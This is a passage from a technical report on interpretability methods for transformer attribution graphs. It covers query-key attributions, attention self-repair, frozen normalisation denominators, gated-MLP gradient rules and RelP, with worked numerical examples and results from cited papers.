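The feature activations are z_m at the query position and z′_n at the key position. The vectors q_m and k_n are the features' decoder vectors multiplied by the head's query and key matrices, and q_b and k_b come from the biases. Kamath and colleagues also include error vectors, which are the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. They call each term a query-key (QK) attribution, and the terms add up exactly to the attention score.

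Suppose the attention score for "Sally" is 5. An "aunt or uncle" feature on the query side and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on the key side might together contribute 4, and the query bias and a general "name" feature might together contribute 1. This kind of explanation attributes the score to pairs of features. The first pair's contribution depends on both features, so an edge from one feature can't represent it.

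To connect the scores to the graph, one must also know which heads carry an edge. This is hard with transcoders, because features several layers apart can interact through exponentially many chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues instead place autoencoder features on the residual stream at every layer and compute edges only between adjacent layers, so a path can pass through at most one head. The contribution of head h to the edge from s to t, its head loading, is

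a_s a_t · (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · p_h(s, t),

where a_s and a_t are the activations, v_s and v_t are the decoder vectors, O_h V_h is the head's OV matrix, and p_h(s, t) is the weight with which the target's position attends to the source's. Summing over heads gives the attention part of the edge. This weight is still the stored one. The graph therefore remains a frozen graph, and the QK attributions are a second explanation, attached to each important head, of why its weight was large.

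### What the query-key attributions recovered

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the edges from "Sally" to "say Sally" run through a small set of heads. The QK attributions suggest that these heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested the second reason by scaling down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token. They did this only in the key input of the selected heads, so the content being copied did not change. The model stopped producing "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

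Another set of heads marks "Sally" as an aunt's name by moving information from "Aunt" to the next token. These heads attend to "Aunt" mostly because "first name" features on the query side match "title before a name" features on the key side. The analysis leaves open the role of position, which should matter when a text mentions several aunts.

On the multiple-choice prompt, the heads that carry the "B" information respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the attention score comes from the query bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and the tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The team suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and injected them into option A or C, and reports that the effects on the model's answer support the mechanism. The origin of the "correct answer" features is only partly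 clear because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

In a third case, the model is asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It says "Yes", but with "red" in place of "yellow" it says "No". The two frozen graphs don't explain why the answers differ. In both, generic noun features and some "banana" features on the "banana" token feed the features that lead to the answer. The head loadings do explain the difference, since different heads carry the edges in the two cases. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the query input of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

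These interventions are stronger evidence than the decompositions, which add up by construction. But they cover only a handful of chosen prompts, and Kamath and colleagues do not estimate how often the method finds a mechanism that survives such a test. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread has since described a "fuzzy" induction head in poetry. A copying head would match "the current token is X" with "token after X", but this head's attributions from "gleam" back to the end of the line with "dream" involved the "ea" sound at the end of a line.

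### What the extra explanation costs

The method of Kamath and colleagues explains attention scores, but what a head copies depends on attention weights, and each position's weight also depends on the scores at the other positions. A score of 5 gives a weight of 0.99 if the two other positions score 0. If one of them scores 8, the weight is 0.05, although the decomposition of the 5 hasn't changed. The method can decompose the scores at every position, including negative contributions, but someone has to go through these decompositions by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

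Switching to autoencoder features on the residual stream has a further drawback, because an edge between adjacent layers can then pass through the original MLP. Such an edge depends on a gradient through nonlinear neurons, unlike an edge between transcoder features, and may hold only very locally. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they tried accumulated more reconstruction error, and error nodes then dominated the attributions. One alternative kept the transcoders and added features for each attention layer's output, and another replaced the attention layers with a transcoder-like network.

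The number of terms is also a problem. With a hundred active features at each of two positions, one head's score has 10,000 feature pairs, and an edge may depend on many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) addresses this by retraining the model to attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of an edge's attribution took on average 16.1 times fewer query-key position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in ordinary GPT-2. The explanations are shorter, but they describe the retrained model rather than the original. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for query-key features in the unmodified model, without training an autoencoder.

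Another option is to replace the attention layers too. The research group OpenMOSS builds graphs with nodes for sparse attention units, and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia offers such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The units come from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which trains many small heads, only a few of them active on any token, to reproduce an attention layer. The QK circuits of these heads differ from the original ones, so a replacement head may attend to a token for a different reason than the original model does.

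### Why unfreezing is not a simple cure

Letting the gradient flow through the softmax includes both routes in each edge, but the gradient can be tiny exactly where attention matters. For example, if a head has scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, its weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and its output is 0.997.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient times score, for either 5 | 0.008 |
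| Set one 5 to zero | output falls by 0.003 |
| Set both to zero | output falls by 0.330 |

If one score drops, the softmax moves its weight to the other position, which holds the same value. Weight moves to the position with value 0 only when both scores drop. An experimenter who tests the scores one at a time, or relies on the gradient, would conclude that neither score matters.

Joakim Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They write p_j for a weight, S_j for its score and g_j for the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, and derive

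∂f/∂S_j = p_j Σ_k p_k (g_j − g_k), with the sum over all other positions k.

A position contributes to this sum only if it has both a noticeable weight and a different effect on the output. In the example, the second position has a noticeable weight but no difference in effect, and the third has hardly any weight, although its effect is different. The result is 0.498 · 0.003 ≈ 0.0017, and multiplying it by the score of 5 gives 0.008.

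Gradient times score also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Scores of 0, 0 and −5 produce the same attention pattern, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The product is then zero for the first two positions, and setting their scores to zero changes nothing. The 0.33 in the table is therefore the effect of giving all three positions equal scores. Any claim about the importance of attention needs such a comparison.

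When the attention pattern is not frozen, the edges also no longer sum to the output. With the pattern frozen, the value route alone sums to the output, 0.997. With it unfrozen, the query and key routes each add 0.017, for a total of 1.03, if the queries, keys and values are linear in the nodes and have no biases. The excess is small here only because the softmax gradient is small. Edin and colleagues give an example with a larger excess, using the product of query and key. With an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, the product is 12 · 15 = 180, but gradient times input gives 360, because it counts the whole product once through each factor.

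### Changing the gradient instead

As a remedy, Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which keeps attention unfrozen and changes the backward pass. GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by a temperature T first so that the weights become more equal. It also halves the gradients where two factors multiply, to correct the double counting, and freezes the normalisation denominators.

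With a softmax temperature of T = 2, the weights in the example become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. Using these weights in the gradient formula raises the product for each 5 from 0.008 to 0.095, or to half of that if the factor 1/T from the derivative is kept. Without that factor, the products for the two 5s sum to 0.19, which is closer to their joint effect of 0.33. But the result is no longer the gradient of anything the model computes, so there is no reason to expect the scores to add up to a target's activation.

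To see how common self-repair is, Edin and colleagues took the most influential 1% of attention weights and kept the cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects on the output. They found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately, and the high-temperature gradient approximated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

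GIM also did well on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how much of a model's behaviour the selected circuits preserve. Its average score was 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching and 1.56 for the best version with integrated gradients. On the benchmark's other metric, which ignores the signs of the attributions, GIM was about as good as integrated gradients.

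The softmax temperature change may contribute little to GIM's performance. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three modifications in turn, but only in tests of input-token attribution, where a good method should give high scores to tokens whose removal changes the prediction. On one question-answering dataset with Gemma-2 2B, full GIM scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without frozen normalisation and 0.09 without the halving. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, removing the temperature change lowered GIM's score in 17, usually by less than 0.05, and raised it in 9. Self-repair is therefore widespread, but the evidence that correcting for it improves attributions is fairly weak.

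The joint effect is not always the right one to estimate. GIM assumes that an upstream change affects all the competing scores at once. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for some inputs and changes, and that when only one score would change, its individual effect should be estimated instead.

### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues addressed a different failure, saturation. Suppose one position has an attention score of 10 and a value of 1, and another has a score of 0 and a value of 0. The first position's attention weight is almost 1, where the softmax is nearly flat, so the gradient times the score is only about 0.0005. But replacing the key so that the score drops to 0 halves the output. No second position compensates here, so a single intervention is enough to show the effect that the gradient misses.

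Their correction, part of the method AtP*, recomputes the attention weights with the replaced query or key and uses the gradient only from there on:

estimate = Σ_j (p_j,patched − p_j,original) · ∂f/∂p_j

This gives the correct 0.5 in the saturated example, since the output is linear in the weights. It also helps with scores of 5, 5 and 0 when the query changes. Setting the query to zero brings all three scores to zero, and the corrected estimate is the full 0.33, compared with 0.017 from the ordinary gradient. But changing one key affects only one score. The correction then reproduces that key's individual effect of 0.003, and separate estimates for the two keys still miss their joint effect.

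Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on queries, keys, values and head outputs in Pythia-12B, again with the Barcelona prompt. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, often ones whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. The correction fixed many of these rankings and accounted for most of the improvement on this prompt, more than GradDrop did. Applying it to all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. Kramár and colleagues compared rankings, not effect sizes, so their result is little evidence of how well the correction would work as an edge weight.

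Both remedies correct only the softmax step. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds, which these local corrections cannot capture.

### Splitting the credit without gradients

UNPACK, the method introduced in *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), uses no gradients. It starts from each component's contribution to the output logit and passes that credit backwards. At an attention head, it divides the credit among the positions the head read from, and then among the earlier components that produced the keys, queries and values. It produces a list of paths from input tokens to the output and labels each step through a head as a key, query or value step. The method needs only one forward pass.

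UNPACK was tested on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Alice". Earlier intervention studies had found that GPT-2 small solves this task partly through the query route, since some heads detect the repeated name and change where later heads attend. On 100 prompts, versions of UNPACK that followed only the keys gave the correct name more credit than the first mention of the other name in 55% to 78% of cases, compared with 99% for versions that also followed queries and values. The best version also recovered three known connections between groups of heads, each through the expected route. In at least 95% of traces, the expected heads were among the top 100 upstream components, with median ranks between 1 and 3.

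The comparison shows that keys alone are not enough, but Chen and colleagues did not test a version that follows only values, which would be the closest counterpart to a frozen attribution graph. They split credit equally between the three routes by convention, so the split does not measure how much each route mattered on a given prompt. A path's credit also does not predict the effect of removing a component. Long recursions give large scores to MLPs and early heads only because many paths pass through them. Selecting one route at a time revealed the known circuit, but this requires knowing in advance which route to examine, and the method has so far been tried only on this task.

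## Freezing normalisation denominators

An edge computed with a frozen denominator omits the source's effect on the scale of the residual stream, and this can reverse the edge's sign.

### The true derivative and the frozen one

RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 3, divides a vector x by its root mean square r:

y = x / r, with r = √(ε + (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

Here d is the number of entries and ε is a small constant. LayerNorm applies the same formula after subtracting the mean. Both variants then multiply each entry by a learned weight, and LayerNorm adds a learned bias. The mean subtraction, weights and biases can all be folded into the matrices of neighbouring layers, which leaves only the division. The formulas below are for RMSNorm, but they also hold for LayerNorm after the mean is subtracted.

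A small increase in one entry x_i raises y_i directly. It also raises r, at the rate x_i/(d·r), which shrinks every output. The quotient rule combines the two effects:

∂y_j/∂x_i = δ_ij/r − x_i x_j/(d·r³)

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. As matrices, the two derivatives are

true: (I − xxᵀ/(d·r²)) / r

frozen: I / r.

Without ε, d·r² is the squared length of x, and the matrix xxᵀ/(d·r²) picks out the part of any change that points along x. The true derivative subtracts that part. This is correct, since a change along x only makes the vector longer or shorter, and the division undoes it. But gradient times input multiplies the derivative by x itself, and

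(I − xxᵀ/(d·r²)) x = x − x = 0.

The input scores therefore sum to zero, regardless of how later layers use y. With ε included, a fraction ε/r² of the total remains. This fraction is the RMSNorm counterpart of the tiny factor that Ali and colleagues derived for LayerNorm.

### A two-number example

Take x = (3, 4) and ignore ε. Then r = √(25/2) ≈ 3.54, and the first output is 3/3.54 = 0.849.

| | First input (3) | Second input (4) | Sum |
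|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen score for the first output | +0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| True gradient times input | +0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Actual change when the input is set to 0 | −0.849 | +0.566 | −0.283 |

A positive score predicts that the output falls when the input is removed. The frozen rule predicts the first input's effect exactly but gives the second a score of zero, because the second input lowers the first output only by enlarging the denominator. The true gradient predicts the size of this suppression well (0.543 against 0.566), but it underestimates the first input's effect by 36%.

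The frozen rule gives a perfect result for the first input only because that input supplies the whole numerator. If the target is instead the sum of both outputs, 1.98, removing the first input lowers it by 0.566. The frozen score overestimates this fall at 0.849, and the true gradient underestimates it at 0.136.

The accuracy of each method also depends on the intervention. If the second input changes from 4 to −4 rather than to 0, the vector keeps its length and the first output stays at 0.849. The frozen rule correctly predicts no change, while the true gradient predicts a rise of 1.09.

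In a transformer, the vector x is a sum of what many sources wrote. Let u be one source's contribution at the target's position, and let h be the target's pre-activation without its bias. If A is the frozen edge from that source, the true gradient gives

A − h·q, with q = (x·u)/(d·r²).

The number q is the source's share of the stream's squared length. Without ε, the shares add up to 1, and a source that points against the rest of the stream has a negative share. In the example, the shares are 0.36 and 0.64. The second input's frozen score is 0, and subtracting 0.64 · 0.849 from it gives the −0.543 in the table.

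The correction matters most for weak edges into strongly active targets. With h = 5 and a source that supplies 1% of the squared length, the correction is 0.05, which reduces an edge of 1 to 0.95 but changes an edge of 0.02 to −0.03. Shrinking a source's contribution does not shrink the correction relative to the edge, since halving the contribution halves both A and q.

The toy model from the start of the report has such a reversal. With the denominator frozen, the edge from feature s to a target with h = 3 is +1.2. At the target's position, s supplies 42% of the squared length, so the true gradient gives 1.2 − 0.42 × 3 = −0.06. Removing s raises the target by 0.09, which is consistent with the negative sign.

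### Why researchers freeze the denominator anyway

The usual justification for freezing the denominator is Ali and colleagues' conservation argument that the scores should add up to the output. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adopts their rule for both LayerNorm and RMSNorm for the same reason. Arora and colleagues also freeze the RMSNorm denominator, aiming to keep the total score the same from layer to layer.

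Conservation constrains only the sum of the scores, so individual scores can be wrong even when it holds. In the two-number example, scores of 0.849 and 0 add up to the output, but so would 0.425 and 0.425. No pair of scores that adds up to 0.849 can correctly predict the effects of both removals, because the predicted changes would sum to −0.849 and the actual changes sum to −0.283.

Ali and colleagues also have experimental evidence for the rule. They replaced every token of a sentence with a placeholder, restored the original tokens in order of their scores, and recorded how quickly the model's probability for the correct class recovered. The table gives the area under the recovery curve for two of their nine datasets (higher is better).

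| Held constant | SST-2, film reviews | Tweets, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Attention patterns | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Normalisation denominators | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Freezing the denominators alone beat the ordinary gradient on all nine datasets, both in the first test and in a second that removed the least relevant inputs first. Freezing attention alone helped much less, and it slightly worsened the first test's results on two datasets. Freezing the denominators therefore seems to rank inputs better than the ordinary gradient does.

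The test may favour the frozen rule, though, because the rule is most accurate when the length of the residual stream stays the same. A placeholder has its own embedding, so swapping it in probably changes that length less than deleting a vector would. The experiment also ranks only input tokens, so it doesn't show whether an edge between two internal units has the right size or sign.

### Self-repair through the denominator

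Before attribution graphs came into use, researchers noticed that switching off an attention head often does less damage than the head's direct effect suggests. Later parts of the model seem to compensate, an effect the researchers called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that a good part of this compensation came from the final normalisation layer, although they had expected nearly all of it to come from later attention heads and MLP layers.

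Consider a head whose output affects the model only through that layer. Replacing the output changes the correct token's logit by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

S is the denominator before the replacement, S′ is the denominator after it, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with S. A graph with frozen denominators effectively sets S/S′ to 1 and keeps only ΔDE.

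Even a small change in the denominator matters, because it rescales the entire logit. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's direct effect.

Removing a head usually shrinks the denominator because the parts of a model often write in similar directions. When a head strongly promotes the right token, other components probably do too, so removing the head shortens the residual stream vector. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The denominator shrank on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output from unrelated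 text.

Attention and the MLP run in parallel within each Pythia layer, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. This makes last-layer heads a clean test, because any repair must happen in that normalisation. For one last-layer head, replacing its output with zero could even raise the correct token's logit on tokens where the head's direct effect was positive, as in the toy model.

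Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. The figure is rough because ratios for single tokens varied so widely that they capped each one between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they ask readers to treat the result as directional. Elsewhere in the paper, they give about 30% as normalisation's share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

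They conclude that this form of self-repair is a side effect of the arithmetic, and that ablations can push a model into states that no input would produce. They advise either not replacing outputs with zero or freezing LayerNorm during the ablation. Freezing keeps an artificial change of scale out of the result. But an ablation with frozen LayerNorm can't test whether a graph is right to treat normalisation as fixed, because the ablation also holds it fixed.

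### Models without LayerNorm

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* presents models for which a constant denominator is exact. It takes the four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and replaces each LayerNorm denominator with a fixed number, the average standard deviation over a batch of training text. Replacing all the denominators at once broke the models beyond repair, so the paper replaces them one at a time and fine-tunes the model after each step. On a filtered version of the text collection The Pile, the finished models had a loss between 0.03 and 0.1 higher than the best comparison model with LayerNorm. GPT-2 can therefore learn to do nearly as well without a denominator that depends on the input.

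The error of about 50% mentioned at the start of the report comes from the same work. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the team measured each attention head's contribution to the correct token's logit with the denominator frozen, which corresponds to a direct edge into a logit. They compared this with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputed the denominator.

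| Version of GPT-2 Small | Average error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The last row had to be zero because the two calculations are identical when the denominator is constant. The informative results are the 49% and the control, which rules out fine-tuning as the reason for the improvement. Each percentage is the average error divided by the average size of an effect, so individual heads can be much more or less accurate.

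Some of the error may also be harmless, because the formula uses the raw logit of one token, and a change of scale can shift all logits by a common amount, which doesn't affect the model's probabilities. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit for this reason. Still, an error of this size makes a direct edge into a logit an unreliable predictor of the effect of removing its source.

The same models gave a very different result for attribution patching, where removing LayerNorm did not reduce the errors. Many researchers had blamed these errors on LayerNorm, because the gradient vanishes when the patched change points along the residual stream. The team tested this on 480 prompts of the "Alice and Bob went to the store" type, patching the whole residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to do badly. On a scale where positive numbers mean smaller errors than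 in the fine-tuned control, the average change per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

The two results are consistent. A head's direct effect on a logit passes through only one nonlinearity, the final normalisation, so removing that nonlinearity removes the whole error. Attribution patching includes every route through the later attention patterns and MLPs, and their nonlinearities apparently cause most of its error. The first result is more relevant to attribution graphs, because their edges are direct effects. But it concerns whole heads and logits, so edges between transcoder features may not have the same 49% error.

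### What a constant denominator cannot represent

The original GPT-2 makes some use of its denominators, even though the LayerNorm-free models succeed without them. Some neurons in the final MLP layer, called confidence neurons, have large output weights but affect all logits almost equally. Equal shifts don't change the model's probabilities, so these neurons act mainly by increasing the norm of the residual stream. This increases the denominator, which shrinks the differences between logits. If one of two candidate tokens leads by 2 logits, its probability is 88%, but doubling the denominator halves the lead and lowers the probability to 73%.

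*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* identifies the same top three confidence neurons in each version of GPT-2 Medium and replaces their activations with average values. This raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over possible tokens, was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. The paper acknowledges that other changes probably contributed to the overconfidence.

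A frozen attribution graph misses the same effect. Ameisen and colleagues subtract the average unembedding vector when the target is a logit, so a neuron that raises all logits equally gets an edge of about zero. This may be acceptable when explaining why the model preferred one token to another, but a graph meant to explain why the model was unsure would omit the neuron's main function.

The denominators also differ greatly between positions. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the attention layer at layer 3 increases the norm of the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600. After normalisation, another unit's contribution at that position is therefore about a seventh as large as it would have been without the increase. The edges of a frozen graph correctly include this reduction because they use the stored denominator, but none of them shows what made the denominator so large.

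### A conjecture about perturbation sizes

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen denominators also cause a weakness in the local replacement model. When they perturb it and the original model in the same way, the downstream changes point in similar directions, but their sizes can differ enormously after several layers.

Freezing the denominators could plausibly make a perturbation grow from layer to layer. If a perturbation doubles the whole residual stream, the original model's next MLP layer receives the same normalised input as before. With the denominator frozen at its old value, the transcoder replacing that layer receives twice the input. It may then write more to the stream, which enlarges the next transcoder's input.

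This is still a conjecture. Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in both models for the comparison, so attention can't explain the difference, but transcoder errors could. The perturbation sizes were also further off for larger transcoders. Since the denominators are frozen whatever the transcoder's size, freezing them can't be the whole explanation unless larger transcoders are more sensitive to it. A direct test would be to recompute the denominators in the local replacement model, leave everything else frozen, and check whether the perturbation sizes then match those in the original model.

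## Replacing the MLP nonlinearity

When attention patterns and normalisation denominators are frozen, the activation function inside each MLP is the only remaining nonlinearity between units. Two common ways of propagating gradients through it can give the same edge opposite signs.

### One neuron, four treatments

Many current models use the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1:

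SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The gate is almost 1 for large positive inputs and almost 0 for very negative ones. In between, the function reaches its minimum of −0.28 at about x = −1.28. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, has a similar shape.

Take a neuron with x = −2. Its gate is 0.119 and its output is −0.238. The ordinary derivative has one term for the change in x and one for the change in the gate:

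σ(x) + x · σ(x) · (1 − σ(x)) = 0.119 − 0.210 = −0.091.

The frozen-gate rule treats σ(x) as a constant, which leaves only the first term, +0.119. The sign of an edge through this neuron therefore depends on the rule, as it would for any input below −1.28. ReLU neurons don't have this problem, because their gate is either 0 or 1 and the two slopes are the same.

Neither slope is right for every source. The table lists three sources that each supply part of the neuron's input, along with each source's effect on the neuron's output.

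| Source adds | Input without it | True effect | Derivative estimate | Frozen-gate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −3 | −0.096 | −0.091 | +0.119 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.238 | +0.182 | −0.238 |
| −3 | +1 | −0.969 | +0.272 | −0.358 |

The derivative is accurate for the smallest contribution and has the wrong sign for the other two. The frozen gate is exact for the source that supplies the whole input, because removing that source makes x 0, where SiLU is also 0.

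For a function of one input, integrated gradients (IG) computes the average slope between a baseline and the input. Multiplying this slope by the change in input gives the true change in output. On the path from 0 to −2, the average slope is +0.119, the same as the frozen gate. Freezing a single neuron's gate is therefore equivalent to IG with a baseline of zero, but doesn't require computing gradients along the path. Other baselines give different slopes, such as +0.323 from +1 and −0.096 from −3. In practice, programs approximate the average with a limited number of points. Ten evenly spaced points from −0.2 to −2 give 0.090 instead of 0.119.

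A transcoder removes the neuron from the calculation, but a transcoder that reproduces an MLP's output at one point may still respond differently to changes. Suppose one feature has to reproduce the output of −0.238, and the candidates are ReLU(x + 3) and ReLU(−x − 1). At x = −2 both have activation 1, so with a decoder weight of −0.2 both write −0.2 and leave an error of −0.038. For the source that adds +1, the path value is −0.2 through the first feature and +0.2 through the second, while the true effect is −0.096. The output on this one prompt cannot distinguish the two features, but training on many inputs near −2 would favour the first because it fits SiLU better there.

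| Treatment | What it preserves | What it costs | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local derivative | The response to a tiny change | One backward pass | None, since the change is infinitesimal |
| Frozen gate | The neuron's output, as slope times input | One backward pass | Zero input |
| IG | The total change between two points | One backward pass per step | Whatever the researcher picks |
| Transcoder | The MLP's output, with an error node | Training a network, and an unexplained remainder | Each feature switched off |

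### Products and the half rule

Most recent language models have gated MLPs, in which one matrix computes g, another computes u, and the neuron's activation is SiLU(g) · u. Because SiLU(g) = g · σ(g), freezing σ(g) still leaves the product of g and u, which is not linear in the MLP's input.

Gradient times input counts this product twice, as it does the query-key product. In 2 × 3 = 6, the gradient with respect to the 2 is 3, so the first factor receives an attribution of 2 × 3 = 6. The second factor also receives 6, for a total of 12. The half rule halves both gradients, so each factor receives 3. In code, the product p becomes 0.5 · p + 0.5 · constant(p), which has the same value but half the gradient.

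Arora and colleagues show that the factor of two holds for a whole gated MLP without biases. With σ(g) frozen, doubling the MLP's input quadruples its output, and for any function with this property the gradient-times-input scores sum to twice the output. Without the half rule, a path's score doubles each time the path passes through a gated MLP. A path through ten of them would score 1,024 times too high relative to a path through none, so the error affects the ranking of paths as well as the size of their scores.

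One argument for the equal split uses Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be removed. Removing the 2 first lowers the product from 6 to 0, and removing it second changes nothing, so its average effect is 3. IG also gives 3 to each factor when both start at zero.

The half rule is less accurate when a source influences the factors unequally. If one source supplies the 2 and another the 3, removing either reduces the product by 6, but the half rule gives 3. If a source supplies half of each factor, removing it reduces the product by 6 − 1 · 1.5 = 4.5. The half rule also gives 3 in this case, and the ordinary gradient gives 6. Edin and colleagues, who use the same correction in GIM, concede that dividing by two is too coarse for components that influence one factor more than the other.

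The two rules interact. For a gated neuron with g = −2 and u = 3, the activation is −0.238 · 3 = −0.715, and the scores are as follows (sums use unrounded values):

| Treatment | Score of g | Score of u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | +0.545 | −0.715 | −0.171 |
| Half rule only | +0.272 | −0.358 | −0.085 |
| Frozen gate only | −0.715 | −0.715 | −1.430 |
| Frozen gate and half rule | −0.358 | −0.358 | −0.715 |
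| IG from zero | −0.059 | −0.656 | −0.715 |

Only the last two treatments give attributions that sum to the activation, and they divide it very differently. The frozen gate and IG therefore agree for a plain SiLU neuron but not for a gated one. IG attributes little to g because the derivative of SiLU changes sign as g goes from 0 to −2, and it is negative near −2, where u is largest on the path.

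### RelP as a package of rules

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combined these treatments in RelP, published in August 2025. Its rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through a network while trying to keep the total constant from layer to layer. The rules produce the coefficient ρ that replaces the gradient in attribution patching:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ρ.

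Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The paper lists a rule for each operation in a transformer, but its experiments did not use all of them:

| Operation | Rule | Use in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Freeze the denominator | All models |
| GELU or SiLU | Freeze the gate | All models |
| Linear layer | Ordinary gradient | All models |
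| Gate product | Half rule | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 only |
| Attention | Freeze the pattern | None |

The other models, GPT-2 and Pythia, have no gate products. In these experiments, RelP therefore let gradients flow through the attention patterns, unlike the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

The main test used 100 pairs of prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store", with the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the true effect of each replacement by activation patching and correlated it with the estimates from attribution patching and RelP. A correlation of 1 means the estimates are exactly proportional to the true effects, apart from a constant offset. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

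| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
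| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin for MLP outputs. But its correlations were much lower in Qwen2-7B, the largest model. The comparisons cover only one task and one model of that size, so it is unclear whether size is the reason. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all exactly three times too large would still have a correlation of 1. This is a problem when interpreting an edge weight as an amount, though not when ranking components.

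A second experiment used RelP and ten-step IG to find the sparse autoencoder features behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The resulting circuits were about equally faithful, but RelP used a fraction of the compute. RelP did somewhat better for neuron circuits and for feature circuits without the error nodes of attention and MLP layers.

### Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues developed nearly the same method at the same time, also freezing attention patterns, and applied it to single neurons. For each of four subject–verb agreement tasks, they scored the units of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 sentence pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs, using the same ablation as in their edge comparison. They also tested completeness, which is how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

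With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests. IG needed more neurons to reach the same faithfulness, and it needed ten backward passes, while RelP needed one. RelP also helped when the units were the coordinates of the MLP outputs or of the residual stream. When the units were autoencoder features, RelP helped only slightly on MLP outputs and not at all on the residual stream. The paper does not explain why the advantage disappeared for residual-stream features.

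The choice of units affected circuit size more than the choice of gradient did. Earlier work usually defined "neurons" as the coordinates of an MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, before the second matrix mixes them. When both were scored with IG, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The choice of units may also explain why Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who followed the earlier set-up, needed roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half of the behaviour of the much smaller Pythia-70M.

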